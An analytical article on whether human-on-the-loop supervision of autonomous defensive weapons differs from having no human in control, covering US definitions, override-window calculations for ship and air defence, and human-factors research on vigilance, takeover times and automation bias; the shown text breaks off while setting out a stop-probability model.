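# Whether human-on-the-loop weapon supervision differs from having no human in control

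## What on-the-loop supervision is, and the claim that it amounts to no control

Under human-on-the-loop supervision, a weapon selects targets and fires at them by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Armed forces use it mainly to defend bases, ships and vehicles against missiles, rockets and drones that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking, and a person can be in it, on it or out of it. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries whose defensive systems had a supervised mode. Critics argue that a person with only seconds to object has no control and the weapon in effect operates alone, while defenders argue that the person still limits what it does.

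### One missile, three arrangements

Suppose a missile is flying towards a warship. The ship's radar detects it, a computer classifies it as hostile and calculates an interception, and an officer sits at the console.

If the officer is in the loop, the computer displays the proposed engagement (the firing of a weapon at one selected target) and launches no interceptor until the officer authorises it. If the officer is on the loop, the computer displays the same engagement and fires unless the officer stops it. Stopping one engagement is called a veto, and the officer who can do so is the supervisor. If the officer is out of the loop, the computer fires and nobody can intervene, at least for some period, perhaps because the console has no stop control or because jamming has cut the link to an operator on shore.

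The radar, the computer and the interceptor can be identical in all three cases. Scharre and Horowitz stress that the categories describe the relationship between person and machine, not how sophisticated the machine is. A land mine with a simple mechanical switch leaves everyone out of the loop once somebody has armed it, while a far more sophisticated missile system keeps a person in the loop if it waits for approval.

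Some systems have both a semi-automatic mode, in which the system prepares an engagement but does not fire until a person authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. The officer has the same screen and the same time to act in both modes, but if the officer does nothing, the system fires only in automatic mode.

| Arrangement | What the person can do | What happens if the person does nothing |
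|---|---|---|
| In the loop (semi-automatic mode) | Authorise the engagement | The weapon holds fire |
| On the loop (automatic mode) | Veto the engagement | The weapon fires |
| Out of the loop | Nothing, at least for some period | The weapon fires |

An officer who is distracted, puzzled by conflicting readings, or dead is as silent as one who has checked the target and consents to firing. In semi-automatic mode the system holds fire in all of these cases, while in automatic mode it fires. Hesitation can let a real missile through in semi-automatic mode, or bring down a friendly aircraft in automatic mode. Which default is worse depends largely on how many of the objects on the screen really are missiles.

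Operators can also face time pressure outside automatic mode. Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down short-range rockets, sends its operator a recommendation, and the operator must give the command to fire almost immediately, according to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. This operator is in the loop but has almost no time to decide.

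C-RAM, an American gun system that destroys incoming rockets and mortar rounds, is harder to label because accounts of its operator's role differ. Human Rights Watch found a US Army publication in which an operator certifies the target, which would put the person in the loop. It also quoted Peter W. Singer, a specialist in robotic warfare, who wrote that the operator has only a veto and half a second to use it, which would put the person on the loop. DiNapoli (2026) notes in *The End of the Loop* that some people count the operator as out of the loop altogether.

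DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, blames the loop labels themselves. They set no threshold for the quality of a person's involvement, so someone who isn't paying attention counts as much as someone who understands the situation. Which label applies also depends on which tasks are counted as part of the loop. He gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process includes steering and deciding to switch the system on, but on the loop if it includes only managing speed and distance.

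### The American definition

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, defines the official US terms. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system designed to let operators step in and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

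Supervised weapons are therefore a kind of autonomous weapon and not an alternative to one. The opposite category is the semi-autonomous weapon system, which its makers intend to engage only the targets that an operator has selected. The department draws its main line at who does the selecting, and on-the-loop weapons fall on the same side of it as weapons that nobody can stop. (Supervision still matters within the autonomous class, since some supervised defensive systems escape a senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass.)

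The definition depends on how a weapon is designed, so a weapon still counts as operator-supervised even when its operator had no time to intervene. The phrase "unacceptable levels of damage" also allows for some damage before the operator acts. The drafters seem to have been at least as concerned with ending a run of bad shots as with preventing the first. The text dates from January 2023. Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that, as of July 2026, the Pentagon was partway through a 90-day review of it.

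According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch draw the boundary in much the same place, at selecting and engaging targets without human input at the time, which includes platforms that are decades old. Scharre and Horowitz thought in 2015 that any definition covering large numbers of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong, because it missed what people feared about future ones. On their view, a supervised air-defence gun is a poor model of what activists want to ban.

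### The collapse claim

The critics' argument, which may be called the collapse claim, runs like this:

1. The veto is all that separates a weapon with a person on the loop from a weapon with everyone out of it.
2. To use a veto, the supervisor must notice the intended engagement, judge that it is wrong, and act.
3. The override window, the time between the moment the supervisor could first know of the engagement and the last moment a veto can work, is only seconds long.
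4. People cannot notice, judge and act in a few seconds.
5. So the difference between on the loop and out of the loop is nominal.

Human Rights Watch gave an early version of this claim in 2012. It defined fully autonomous weapons to include, besides out-of-the-loop weapons, those with a person on the loop that are "effectively out-of-the-loop weapons because the supervision is so limited". The definition therefore covers only those on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is very limited, and it leaves open how many those are. The organisation did not apply it even to the obvious candidates, C-RAM and similar defences, which it classed as automatic, a step short of full autonomy. It wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. It did report doubts about whether the operators of these defences could supervise them effectively, and it cited automation bias, the tendency to accept a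 machine's output without checking it against other evidence.

Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons but wanted them to have a human override, accepted the principle behind this claim. Human Rights Watch cited him in a footnote as writing that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". Thurnher and his opponents disagreed about how often that happens.

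The claim has since become broader. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argued in a 2026 policy paper that on-the-loop oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions" because of automation bias, short decision windows and the mismatch between machine speed and human thought. The group wrote that an operator who cannot process and override a recommendation in the time available is "witnessing an automated decision". Yet it also wants Congress to require a window of at least five seconds before autonomous lethal engagements, with an exclusion for time-critical defensive systems. That proposal makes sense only if a few seconds are sometimes enough for an operator to exercise control. The group also cites Aegis and Patriot, the American naval and land-based air-defence systems, as keeping decisions within human comprehension with windows in the "low single-digit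 seconds".

The argument is valid, so its conclusion depends on whether its premises are true. Whether the window is short and people are too slow for it are factual questions, and the answers may vary from weapon to weapon. Supporters of automatic modes concede a good part of these premises. Scharre and Horowitz explain that these modes exist for attacks in which the engagement would be over before a human could respond. But a person who is too slow to approve every shot may still be fast enough to veto one. In a saturation attack, with so many incoming weapons that people cannot handle each separately, authorising twenty interceptions takes twenty acts, while stopping a single mistaken one takes only one, although the supervisor has to pick it out from the other nineteen.

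The conclusion follows if supervisors truly "cannot" veto in the time available. If they can do so, but rarely, the premises support only the weaker conclusion that supervision adds little, and even a rare veto could save an aircraft's crew.

Another difficulty is that the argument also applies to weapons with a person in the loop. If hurried supervision doesn't count as supervision, hurried approval presumably doesn't count as approval. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an essay on the war in Ukraine, describes Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week for people to validate, and asks when that validation becomes a fiction. Critics can accept that the argument covers both kinds of weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) includes a demand that life-and-death decisions not be "de facto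 automated", which fits both cases. But the two still differ when the person runs out of time, because a weapon that needs approval holds fire and a supervised one shoots.

### The reply

Defenders of on-the-loop supervision mostly reject the premise that the veto is the supervisor's only power. A supervisor also chooses when to activate the system, can halt later shots after a bad one, and can change the mode, such as from automatic back to semi-automatic. None of these has to happen within the override window of a single engagement. The Department of Defense requires interfaces with clear procedures for trained operators "to activate and deactivate system functions", which is a broader power than vetoing a shot.

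The Cipher Brief essay argues for giving up human approval of each shot. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone attacks incoming Russian drones under rules of engagement that people set beforehand, without waiting for a person to approve each interception. The essay argues that requiring approval during a saturation attack could lead to more civilian and military deaths than it prevented, and that accountability has to come from the design of the whole operation, not from an operator's final approval under fire.

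Only some of the powers in this reply distinguish supervised weapons from unsupervised ones, though defenders tend to group them together. People who are out of the loop can also choose when to activate a weapon, as someone laying a mine chooses the place and the day. They can also limit its time and area of operation. The Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons, supervised or not, to complete their engagements within a period and region consistent with the commander's intentions, or else break off or seek further input. Such limits are a reason to think that a person has some control over the weapon, but they don't distinguish supervised weapons from unsupervised ones. Halting further fire and changing the mode do, because both need somebody watching while the weapon is working.

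The critics' conclusion could mean either that on-the-loop supervision is no better than having people out of the loop, or that it amounts to no human control. The second claim is stronger, and it follows from the first only if people who are out of the loop have no control at all, which many defenders deny.

### Three questions that the debate mixes

Much of the argument is confused because people are answering different questions. Engineers can determine whether a veto exists by examining the console, the communications link and the procedures. The American definition of a supervised weapon requires little more than the existence of a veto.

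Inspecting the console can show that a supervisor has a veto, but not whether the veto changes outcomes. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, objects that control cannot consist of "having a kill-switch that you'll never touch". The objection is fair, but a switch may go untouched because the supervisor was too slow or too trusting, or because the weapon never picked a wrong target. The veto's effect depends on how many of the engagements that should not happen the supervisor would stop in time. If the answer is none, the claim that on-the-loop supervision amounts to no control is right about the veto, even if the equipment allows the supervisor to intervene.

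Besides disagreeing about facts, the two sides disagree about whether anything other than the veto counts as control. Holland Michel reports that for some people control means a hand on the trigger, while others would say that an engineer who coded part of the targeting during development exercised control. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, where the system depends on a person, for example because an operator can override it, from indirect control, where people have grounds to trust how it will perform. They quote a US delegation to the international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator "reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgment, and that people can also use automation to carry out their judgments. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026)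 records that several states want human judgment and control throughout a weapon's life, which also goes far beyond a veto.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A careless commander could switch on a weapon with an excellent veto beneath a busy civilian air route, while another weapon with a useless veto could run for ten minutes over a stretch of sea where only enemy missiles fly. A test based only on the supervisor's chance to object would pass the first weapon and fail the second.

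## How long the override window is

The claim that on-the-loop supervision amounts to having no human in control depends on the override window lasting only a few seconds. A few distances and speeds determine the longest possible window for any particular weapon and threat.

### The latest moment to fire

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile at distance Rd, and the missile flies straight at the ship at speed v. The crew wants to destroy it at a distance of at least Ri, because wreckage from a closer interception could still hit the ship. The interceptor flies at an average speed u. After detection, the system needs a processing time t to form a track (its representation of the object), classify it and calculate an interception. Only then can it alert the supervisor to the planned launch.

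The missile takes (Rd − Ri)/v seconds to fly from the point of detection to the nearest acceptable intercept point. The interceptor needs Ri/u seconds to reach the same point, so it must leave that much earlier. The supervisor learns of the intended engagement t seconds after detection. The time left over is the override window before launch, W:

W = (Rd − Ri)/v − Ri/u − t

If W comes out negative, the ship can't intercept the missile at an acceptable distance even with nobody supervising.

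The length of the override window usually depends most on detection range and the missile's speed. Each extra kilometre of warning adds 1.4 seconds against a missile flying at 700 metres per second and 3.7 seconds against one at 270. Faster processing also gives the supervisor more time, provided the system doesn't use the time saved to fire sooner. Depending on the design, automation can therefore lengthen the window or leave the supervisor too little time to intervene. Ousborne, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, called for more automation in ship defence to shorten reaction time, and in the same passage for better means for commanders to direct and monitor it.

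### An illustrative example

Missiles that skim the sea are hard to defend against because the Earth's curvature hides them. A radar can first detect one at a distance in kilometres of roughly 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. A radar 15 metres up can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 25.2 km away.

The other values are illustrative and don't describe any particular ship. The nearest acceptable intercept is at 3 km, the interceptor averages 900 metres per second, and processing takes 8 seconds. That processing time is realistic, since the National Research Council's *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) uses the same reaction time for its hypothetical surface-to-air missile system.

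| | Subsonic missile (270 m/s) | Supersonic missile (700 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Missile's flight from 25.2 km to 3 km | 82.2 s | 31.7 s |
| Interceptor's flight to 3 km | −3.3 s | −3.3 s |
| Processing | −8 s | −8 s |
| Longest override window | about 71 s | about 20 s |

According to Defencyclopedia's blog article *How to shoot down anti-ship missiles* (2014), a ship has 60 to 120 seconds to react to a subsonic sea-skimming missile and 20 to 40 seconds to react to a supersonic one.

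Raising the radar to 60 metres would extend its view to about 41 km and the supersonic window to about 43 seconds, but few ships can carry a heavy radar that high. Linking ships' radars is more practical. Keller, in *Precision sensors like the Raytheon SPY-6 radar can help defend U.S. Navy*, describes networked radars that let one ship warn another of missiles still below the second ship's horizon.

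Faster missiles shorten the window. With the values above, it falls to zero at about 1,960 metres per second, nearly six times the speed of sound. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, expect the time for a decision to approach zero against hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. But many of these weapons fly far above the waves, so a powerful radar can detect them from much further away than 25 km.

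### Firing early is a design choice

W is the longest window that is physically possible, and a supervisor gets all of it only if the system holds fire until the last moment when an interception is still possible. A system that fires as soon as it has calculated an interception leaves the supervisor almost no time before launch, even when the incoming missile is more than a minute away. Rapier, a British air-defence missile, takes 6 seconds from detecting a target to launching, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017). At that pace, a supervisor has at most 6 seconds to veto a launch.

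Designers have good reasons to fire early. In *Missile Defense Problem*, Boord and Hoffman consider a missile that approaches at the speed of sound and comes into view at 56 km. If the system reacts in 10 seconds and its interceptor is equally fast, the two meet about 26 km away, after the interceptor has flown for 76 seconds.

Because the speeds are equal, each later interceptor would meet the missile at half the previous distance, at about 13, 6.5 and 3.3 km. If the ship fires at once, it gets four attempts outside 3 km, ignoring the time it needs to see whether each shot has hit. Waiting until the last moment leaves it one attempt and gives the supervisor a window of about 136 seconds.

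The designer can also choose a delay in between. In this example, the first launch could wait nearly two minutes and still leave time for a second attempt. Whether to give up two of the four attempts for that delay depends on how often an interceptor misses and how often the system picks a wrong target. A designer who worries only about misses will have the system fire at once, and the supervisor's window will be short mostly because of that choice rather than physics.

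Long windows also raise the question of why anyone would use automatic mode, since an operator with 71 seconds could authorise the shot. Cowen and Williams recommend designs that keep asking the operator for consent except when the available time is close to zero, because people who must act stay more engaged than people who only watch. On that view, a long window favours semi-automatic mode, at least until several missiles arrive together.

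### Windows in different classes of weapon

Override windows vary most in long-range air defence, from minutes to seconds. The Russian S-400 can reportedly engage targets up to 250 km away, and an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second needs more than 16 minutes to cover that distance. Anti-ship ballistic missiles, which arc high and descend very fast, leave far less time. Nieberg (2024), in *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, quotes the captain of the USS Carney, an American destroyer that had been shooting down missiles launched from Yemen, as saying that the whole sequence of defending against one took "nine to 20 seconds". In that time the crew had to establish that the missile was inbound and within reach, and make sure that nobody was on deck. He didn't say which mode the ship was using, so the figure can't establish how long an automatic system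 would have waited before firing.

An aircraft that the system mistakes for a missile can, in theory, give the supervisor a long override window. It often flies high, so radar detects it early, and it may be no faster than a subsonic missile. But the supervisor can't veto an engagement that the system has not yet proposed. If the computer reclassifies a track as hostile only when the aircraft is close, the processing time t has already used up most of the window.

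Close-in naval guns leave much less time for an override. Seaforces Online's *Goalkeeper CIWS* describes a Dutch gun that reportedly takes 5.5 seconds from automatic detection to kill against a sea-skimming missile flying at twice the speed of sound. It opens fire when the missile is 1,500 metres away and destroys it at 300 metres. The missile covers those 1,200 metres in about 1.8 seconds, which leaves at most 3.7 seconds before the first round, and the gun's processing takes up part of that. SIPRI assumes that guns of this type normally run with a person on the loop, because they are a ship's last line of defence.

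These numbers may understate how much warning the supervisor of such a gun has had. A missile at that speed takes about 35 seconds to fly from the horizon to 1,500 metres. If the ship's main radar has followed it, the crew knows well in advance that the gun will fire at anything that gets through, and can use that time to check what the track is before the gun proposes an engagement.

Active protection systems on armoured vehicles leave no time for a human override. They detect an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile and fire a blast or projectile at it just before impact. SIPRI reports that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away, while a system that reacts in half a millisecond can stop one launched from within 10 metres. SIPRI found that all 17 models it surveyed could complete this process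 without human input, too quickly for a person to authorise or supervise the engagement.

The vehicle's crew can still shut the system down, which is why Scharre and Horowitz class such systems as human-supervised, along with Patriot and Aegis. But the crew cannot veto any single engagement, so at that level supervision is no different from having no human in control. Better training or displays would not change that.

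Some automatic weapons allow a long override window. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, can reportedly detect a person 3 km away in daylight. Someone walking straight towards it at 1.5 metres per second would take over half an hour to arrive. The manufacturer first designed it to do everything autonomously, but prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. It now has modes with a person in, on and out of the loop. With so much time available, users had little reason not to keep a person in the loop, and the manufacturer says all of them have chosen to do so.

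### Many targets at once

If eight missiles appear together in the illustrative example and the supervisor examines them one at a time, the 71-second window shrinks to about 9 seconds per missile and the 20-second window to about 2.5 seconds. The case for automatic mode is strongest in this situation, when the supervisor also has the least chance to use a veto.

Dividing by eight overstates the burden in one respect, because a supervisor doesn't have to examine each track equally. The U.S. Army's 1997 field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* calls its approach "management by exception", meaning that controllers step in only to prevent prohibited engagements. Someone looking for the one track that follows an airliner's route can pass quickly over seven that plainly behave like missiles, but only if the display makes the odd one stand out.

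The division is too generous in another respect, because launchers also need time. According to the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001), the launcher for the Rolling Airframe Missile, a short-range naval interceptor, fires one missile every 3 seconds. At that rate, eight launches take 21 seconds from first to last. In the supersonic example the window is about 20 seconds, so a single launcher would have to start firing as soon as it had a solution, and the eighth launch would still be slightly late. The supervisor would have no time before the first launch. Against the subsonic missiles, the supervisor would have about 50 seconds. A second launcher would help in both cases.

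Boord and Hoffman consider simultaneous missile attacks from different directions the worst case for the defence. They add that an attacker can make things worse with a jammer that records the radar's pulses and sends them back after a delay, creating false targets behind the real missile. The supervisor then has to divide the same seconds among more tracks, some of them false.

These weapons handle multiple threats by ranking them. NavWeaps' *30mm Goalkeeper* reports that the Dutch gun can track up to 30 targets and engage the four most urgent, and that it can probably handle two pairs of sea-skimming missiles five seconds apart. A supervisor checking each of those four missiles would have no more time than the gun needs to destroy them.

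Actual attacks are often less concentrated. Nieberg recounts that on 26 December 2023 the USS Laboon, with help from carrier aircraft, shot down 12 drones, three anti-ship ballistic missiles and two cruise missiles over ten hours. That is an average of one weapon every 35 minutes, although they probably came in clusters. The time a supervisor has depends at least as much on the spacing between arrivals as on the size of the attack.

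### The window after launch

For some weapons, the chance to stop an engagement doesn't end at launch. Scharre and Horowitz note that operators can abort or redirect certain guided weapons in flight, such as the latest version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, but can't recall "fire and forget" weapons. A cruise missile may fly for several hours, so operators can have far longer to stop it after launch than before.

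Defensive interceptors fly for seconds. The National Research Council gives 6 to 25 seconds for the Sea Sparrow, a ship-launched interceptor with an automatic fire control system whose operators are there only to intervene. The ship's radar has to illuminate the target continuously because the missile homes in on the reflection, so switching off the beam should leave the missile without guidance. The Rolling Airframe Missile flies for 3 to 10 seconds, and its original version was fire and forget, so operators could not override it after launch.

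Firing early moves part of the supervisor's time from before launch to after it. In the illustrative example, an interceptor launched as soon as processing ends flies for about 20 seconds before meeting the subsonic missile and about 12 seconds before meeting the supersonic one. If the ship waits until the last moment, the flight lasts only 3.3 seconds. A system that fires at once but lets the supervisor abort may preserve a fair amount of control, particularly against fast targets, for which the supervisor has 12 seconds during flight compared with 20 before launch.

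An abort is still worse than a veto before launch. It uses up an interceptor, and ships carry a limited number. The supervisor must find a reason to abort within seconds, and often nothing new has appeared on the screen since launch. If the target was a real missile, the ship has lost time it needed for another shot. The abort also depends on a data link or a radar beam that guides the interceptor, and jamming or damage may disable either one.

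With guns, the supervisor can't recall a bullet but may be able to cut a burst short. The American Phalanx gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute in bursts of 500, according to the National Research Council, so a full burst lasts nearly 7 seconds. Stopping it after one second would hold back about 425 rounds, but the 75 already fired may be enough to destroy an aircraft.

### A five-second minimum

Some reformers want the law to set the window's length, which would take part of the decision away from designers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants a minimum of five seconds between the machine's recommendation and the engagement. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, gives the reasons for this minimum.

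The lower limit comes from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers couldn't build even a minimal understanding of the situation, and their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds. Five seconds is above that minimum and below the upper limit of about ten seconds, which Viteznik takes from combat research where position updates delayed by that long made it significantly harder to tell friend from foe.

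Neither comparison fits well. Three seconds may be too short a minimum, because a driver who looks up sees the road, while a supervisor sees symbols for objects nobody aboard can see. The ten-second finding concerns stale information, so it doesn't show that ten seconds of thought would do harm if the display stayed up to date. The proposal's main combat example doesn't settle the number either. Viteznik writes that the Patriot operator who shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry put the crew's decision time at about a minute. She concedes that her shorter figure doesn't prove five seconds would have prevented the loss. If a trained operator failed with nearly ten seconds, or with a minute, lack of time wasn't the only problem.

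The proposal allows commanders to waive the minimum window. Its exclusion for time-critical defences covers vehicle protection systems, C-RAM and other weapons that intercept incoming munitions, because the munition's flight time limits how long an operator has to override them. This exempts most supervised weapons in use today. It also leaves a gap where the worst errors occur, because the exemption depends on what the target is. A system that mistakes a friendly aircraft for an incoming missile would fire under the exemption.

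One objection to a five-second minimum is that an enemy without such a rule would shoot first. ARI acknowledges that the minimum would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that engage at machine speed, but replies that American systems already have delays from slow data links and limited computing power. This reply is weak because the five seconds would add to those delays, which the enemy may not have.

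The effect of the delay varies a good deal. In the illustrative example, a five-second wait would bring the interception about 1 km closer to the ship, out of some 18 km, against the subsonic missile and about 2 km closer, out of some 11 km, against the supersonic one. A commander could often accept that. But when two armed drones meet at close range, five seconds could decide which of them survives. The objection is therefore strongest for duels between platforms. The proposal covers these by default, so exempting them would require a commander's waiver.

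The minimum also doesn't limit how many engagements can share the same five seconds. If a system recommends eight engagements at once and then waits five seconds, it meets the requirement for all eight, but the supervisor has about 0.6 seconds for each. A rule meant to protect human judgment would have to cap the number of engagements per supervisor as well as set a minimum delay.

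## How quickly and how well a supervisor can object

A long override window helps only if the supervisor can use it. To veto a wrongful engagement, the supervisor must notice that the system is going to fire, work out what the track is, decide to object, and press the control before the window closes. Psychologists have measured each step, but mostly in drivers, pilots and volunteers from the public, and seldom in people who supervise weapons.

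Engineers often place the supervisor on a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a version of it for air-defence officers. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, as in semi-automatic mode. At level 6 the computer gives the operator "a restricted time to veto" before it acts, as in automatic mode. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the operator. On this scale, the claim that on-the-loop supervision amounts to having no human in control means that a level 6 weapon with a veto window of a few seconds is really a level 7 weapon.

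### Noticing

People can see very quickly that something has appeared. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, had 1,469 New Zealanders aged 18 to 65 press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye flashed on a screen. The average response took 231 milliseconds, and they estimated that detecting the target took about 131 of these. Each extra year of age added only about half a millisecond. But the participants knew that a new bull's-eye would appear every second or two and had nothing else to watch for, whereas a supervisor may sit through a whole deployment without seeing one wrongful engagement.

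The longer people watch for brief signals, the less likely they are to detect one. The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed this in laboratory studies from 1948 on. He had begun to study the problem in 1943 because radar operators on British aircraft were failing to spot German submarines, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe two explanations that researchers have pursued since the early 1960s. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may start to demand more evidence before they report one. A weapon supervisor might therefore fail to see that a track is odd, or see it and let it pass. In the second case, a clearer display might not help.

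Drone operators face the same boredom. MIT News describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people supervised four simulated drones in four-hour shifts. The simulation needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and on average they were distracted for almost half of the time. Some good performers were distracted for nearly a third of the shift, and the researchers suggested that some distraction may help people stay alert. That works when a drone can wait a minute for its next instruction, but a supervisor who looks away can miss the whole of a five-second window for objecting.

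Supervisors can also have too much to monitor. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, summarise an experiment in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Performance and situational awareness fell significantly at 16 missiles, whether new targets arrived every four minutes or every two. Studies of air traffic control found a similar limit of about 16 aircraft. These operators had minutes to divide their attention, so a supervisor with only seconds would presumably reach the limit with far fewer tracks.

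### Understanding

The best-studied parallel to a veto is a driver having to take back control of an automated car. The driver has not been steering and must work out what is happening and act on it.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the alert, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Drivers who only had to brake at a bright red stop sign averaged 0.87 seconds. Drivers given a 60-second countdown averaged almost 20 seconds, apparently because they had no need to hurry.

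Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Sound or vibration alert instead of a purely visual one | −1.4 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.0 s |
| Alert instead of no alert | −0.6 s |
| Driver could anticipate the request | −0.5 s |
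| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.2 s |
| Handheld device in use | +1.3 s |
| Large time budget instead of a small one | +1.4 s |

The figures for sound and vibration, for anticipation and for closed eyes each rest on five studies or fewer.

Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) measured how quickly drivers took over from an automated car when there was no urgency. Twenty-six drivers in a simulator either read a newspaper or monitored the system until prompted to take over. Those who were reading responded more slowly and varied more. Response times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). A supervisor who believes that a missile is coming will not take 25 seconds to respond, but the range shows that an average reveals little about the slowest person. Stanton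 urged designers to allow for everyone instead of the typical driver.

After a period of passive monitoring, people seem to take longer to regain control. In a statistical model by Zhang and colleagues, drivers of partly automated cars, who have to keep watching the road, took over in 1.62 seconds. Drivers of more highly automated cars, who may look away, took 2.15 seconds under otherwise similar conditions, though they may also have had more time available. In a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers who had been riding under automation performed worse than those who had been driving by hand. *Tunneled In* (2017) tested 30 drivers whose automation cut out 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a curve, and concluded that those busy with another task need more time to recover.

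Takeover times may also overstate how well drivers respond, because a quick response can be a bad one. Zhang and colleagues note that when drivers had little time to take over, some responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, by Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, therefore treats physical and cognitive control as separate things that a driver has to regain. A supervisor can likewise veto an interception within two seconds without understanding the situation, and may let a real missile through.

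### Deciding and acting

Choosing between two responses takes longer than making one. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production in a visual choice reaction time task*, gave 1,466 people from the same group of volunteers a harder test. They pressed one button for a blue P and another for an orange P, a blue F or an orange F. The average response took 550 milliseconds, more than twice as long as the simple one, and 6.5% of responses were wrong, even though the answer was fully visible and there was no danger. Pressing the button adds almost nothing to the time a veto takes if the control is within reach and works with a single action.

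A supervisor decides whether to object after the system has already given an answer. Automation bias, the tendency to favor a machine's answer, makes the supervisor less likely to object. A related habit is complacency, in which people check a machine less often because it has nearly always been right.

Deferring to the machine can also be sensible. Suppose 99% of the engagements a system proposes are correct, and a supervisor studying the same screen judges right and wrong engagements correctly 90% of the time. In 1,000 proposed engagements, the supervisor would object to 9 of the 10 wrong ones, but also to 99 of the 990 correct ones. Only one objection in twelve would be justified. A supervisor who knows this has good reason to keep quiet, and the wrong engagements then go ahead with the right ones. To object with confidence, the supervisor needs information that is better than the system's,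 or at least independent of it.

In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) describe a "Catch-22" in which armies automate a task because they think the machine does it better than people, but still expect people to override the machine when it is wrong. They write that human limitations make it "nearly impossible" to meet this expectation, although they think design and training can reduce the risk.

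Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security and points out that intervening can make things worse. For example, the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. This only partly supports the case for automatic mode in air defence, because a catapult launch is nearly the same every time, while an air-defence system may encounter an aircraft or a radar fault that nobody planned for.

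### Approving and objecting

If automation bias makes people poor at objecting, research suggests that requiring their approval may not solve the problem. Cummings and colleagues use "management by consent" for automation that needs a person's approval before it acts, and "management by exception" for automation that acts unless a person objects. The psychologists Olson and Sarter studied management by consent with airline pilots in a flight simulator. Some of the automation's proposals conflicted with instructions from air traffic control, and the pilots often missed the conflict and consented anyway, especially under time pressure. Cummings found something similar when she studied the retargeting of cruise missiles in flight. A computer's recommendation sped people up when it was right and made their decisions less accurate when it was wrong.

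A display that makes approval easier can also hide reasons to refuse. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. Military personnel who tried them complained that the detailed one took too much work. With the simpler graphical one, on which a search algorithm had narrowed the options, they felt they could not fully understand the problem.

A person who must approve each shot may judge no better than one who can only veto it, and how much the choice between these modes matters depends on how long the person has to decide.

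### The stop probability

The stop probability is the chance that a supervisor vetoes a wrongful engagement in time. A simple model multiplies three factors:

Stop probability = P(notice) × P(judge correctly, once noticed) × P(response time < W)

The response time runs from the start of the override window, W, to the moment the supervisor presses the control. It covers only supervisors who noticed the engagement and judged it correctly.

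For illustration, suppose that the supervisor notices 90% of wrongful engagements and recognises half of those as wrong. Suppose also that response times are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a median of 3 seconds and a spread (sigma) of 0.6 on the log scale. One in twenty responses would then take longer than about 8 seconds.

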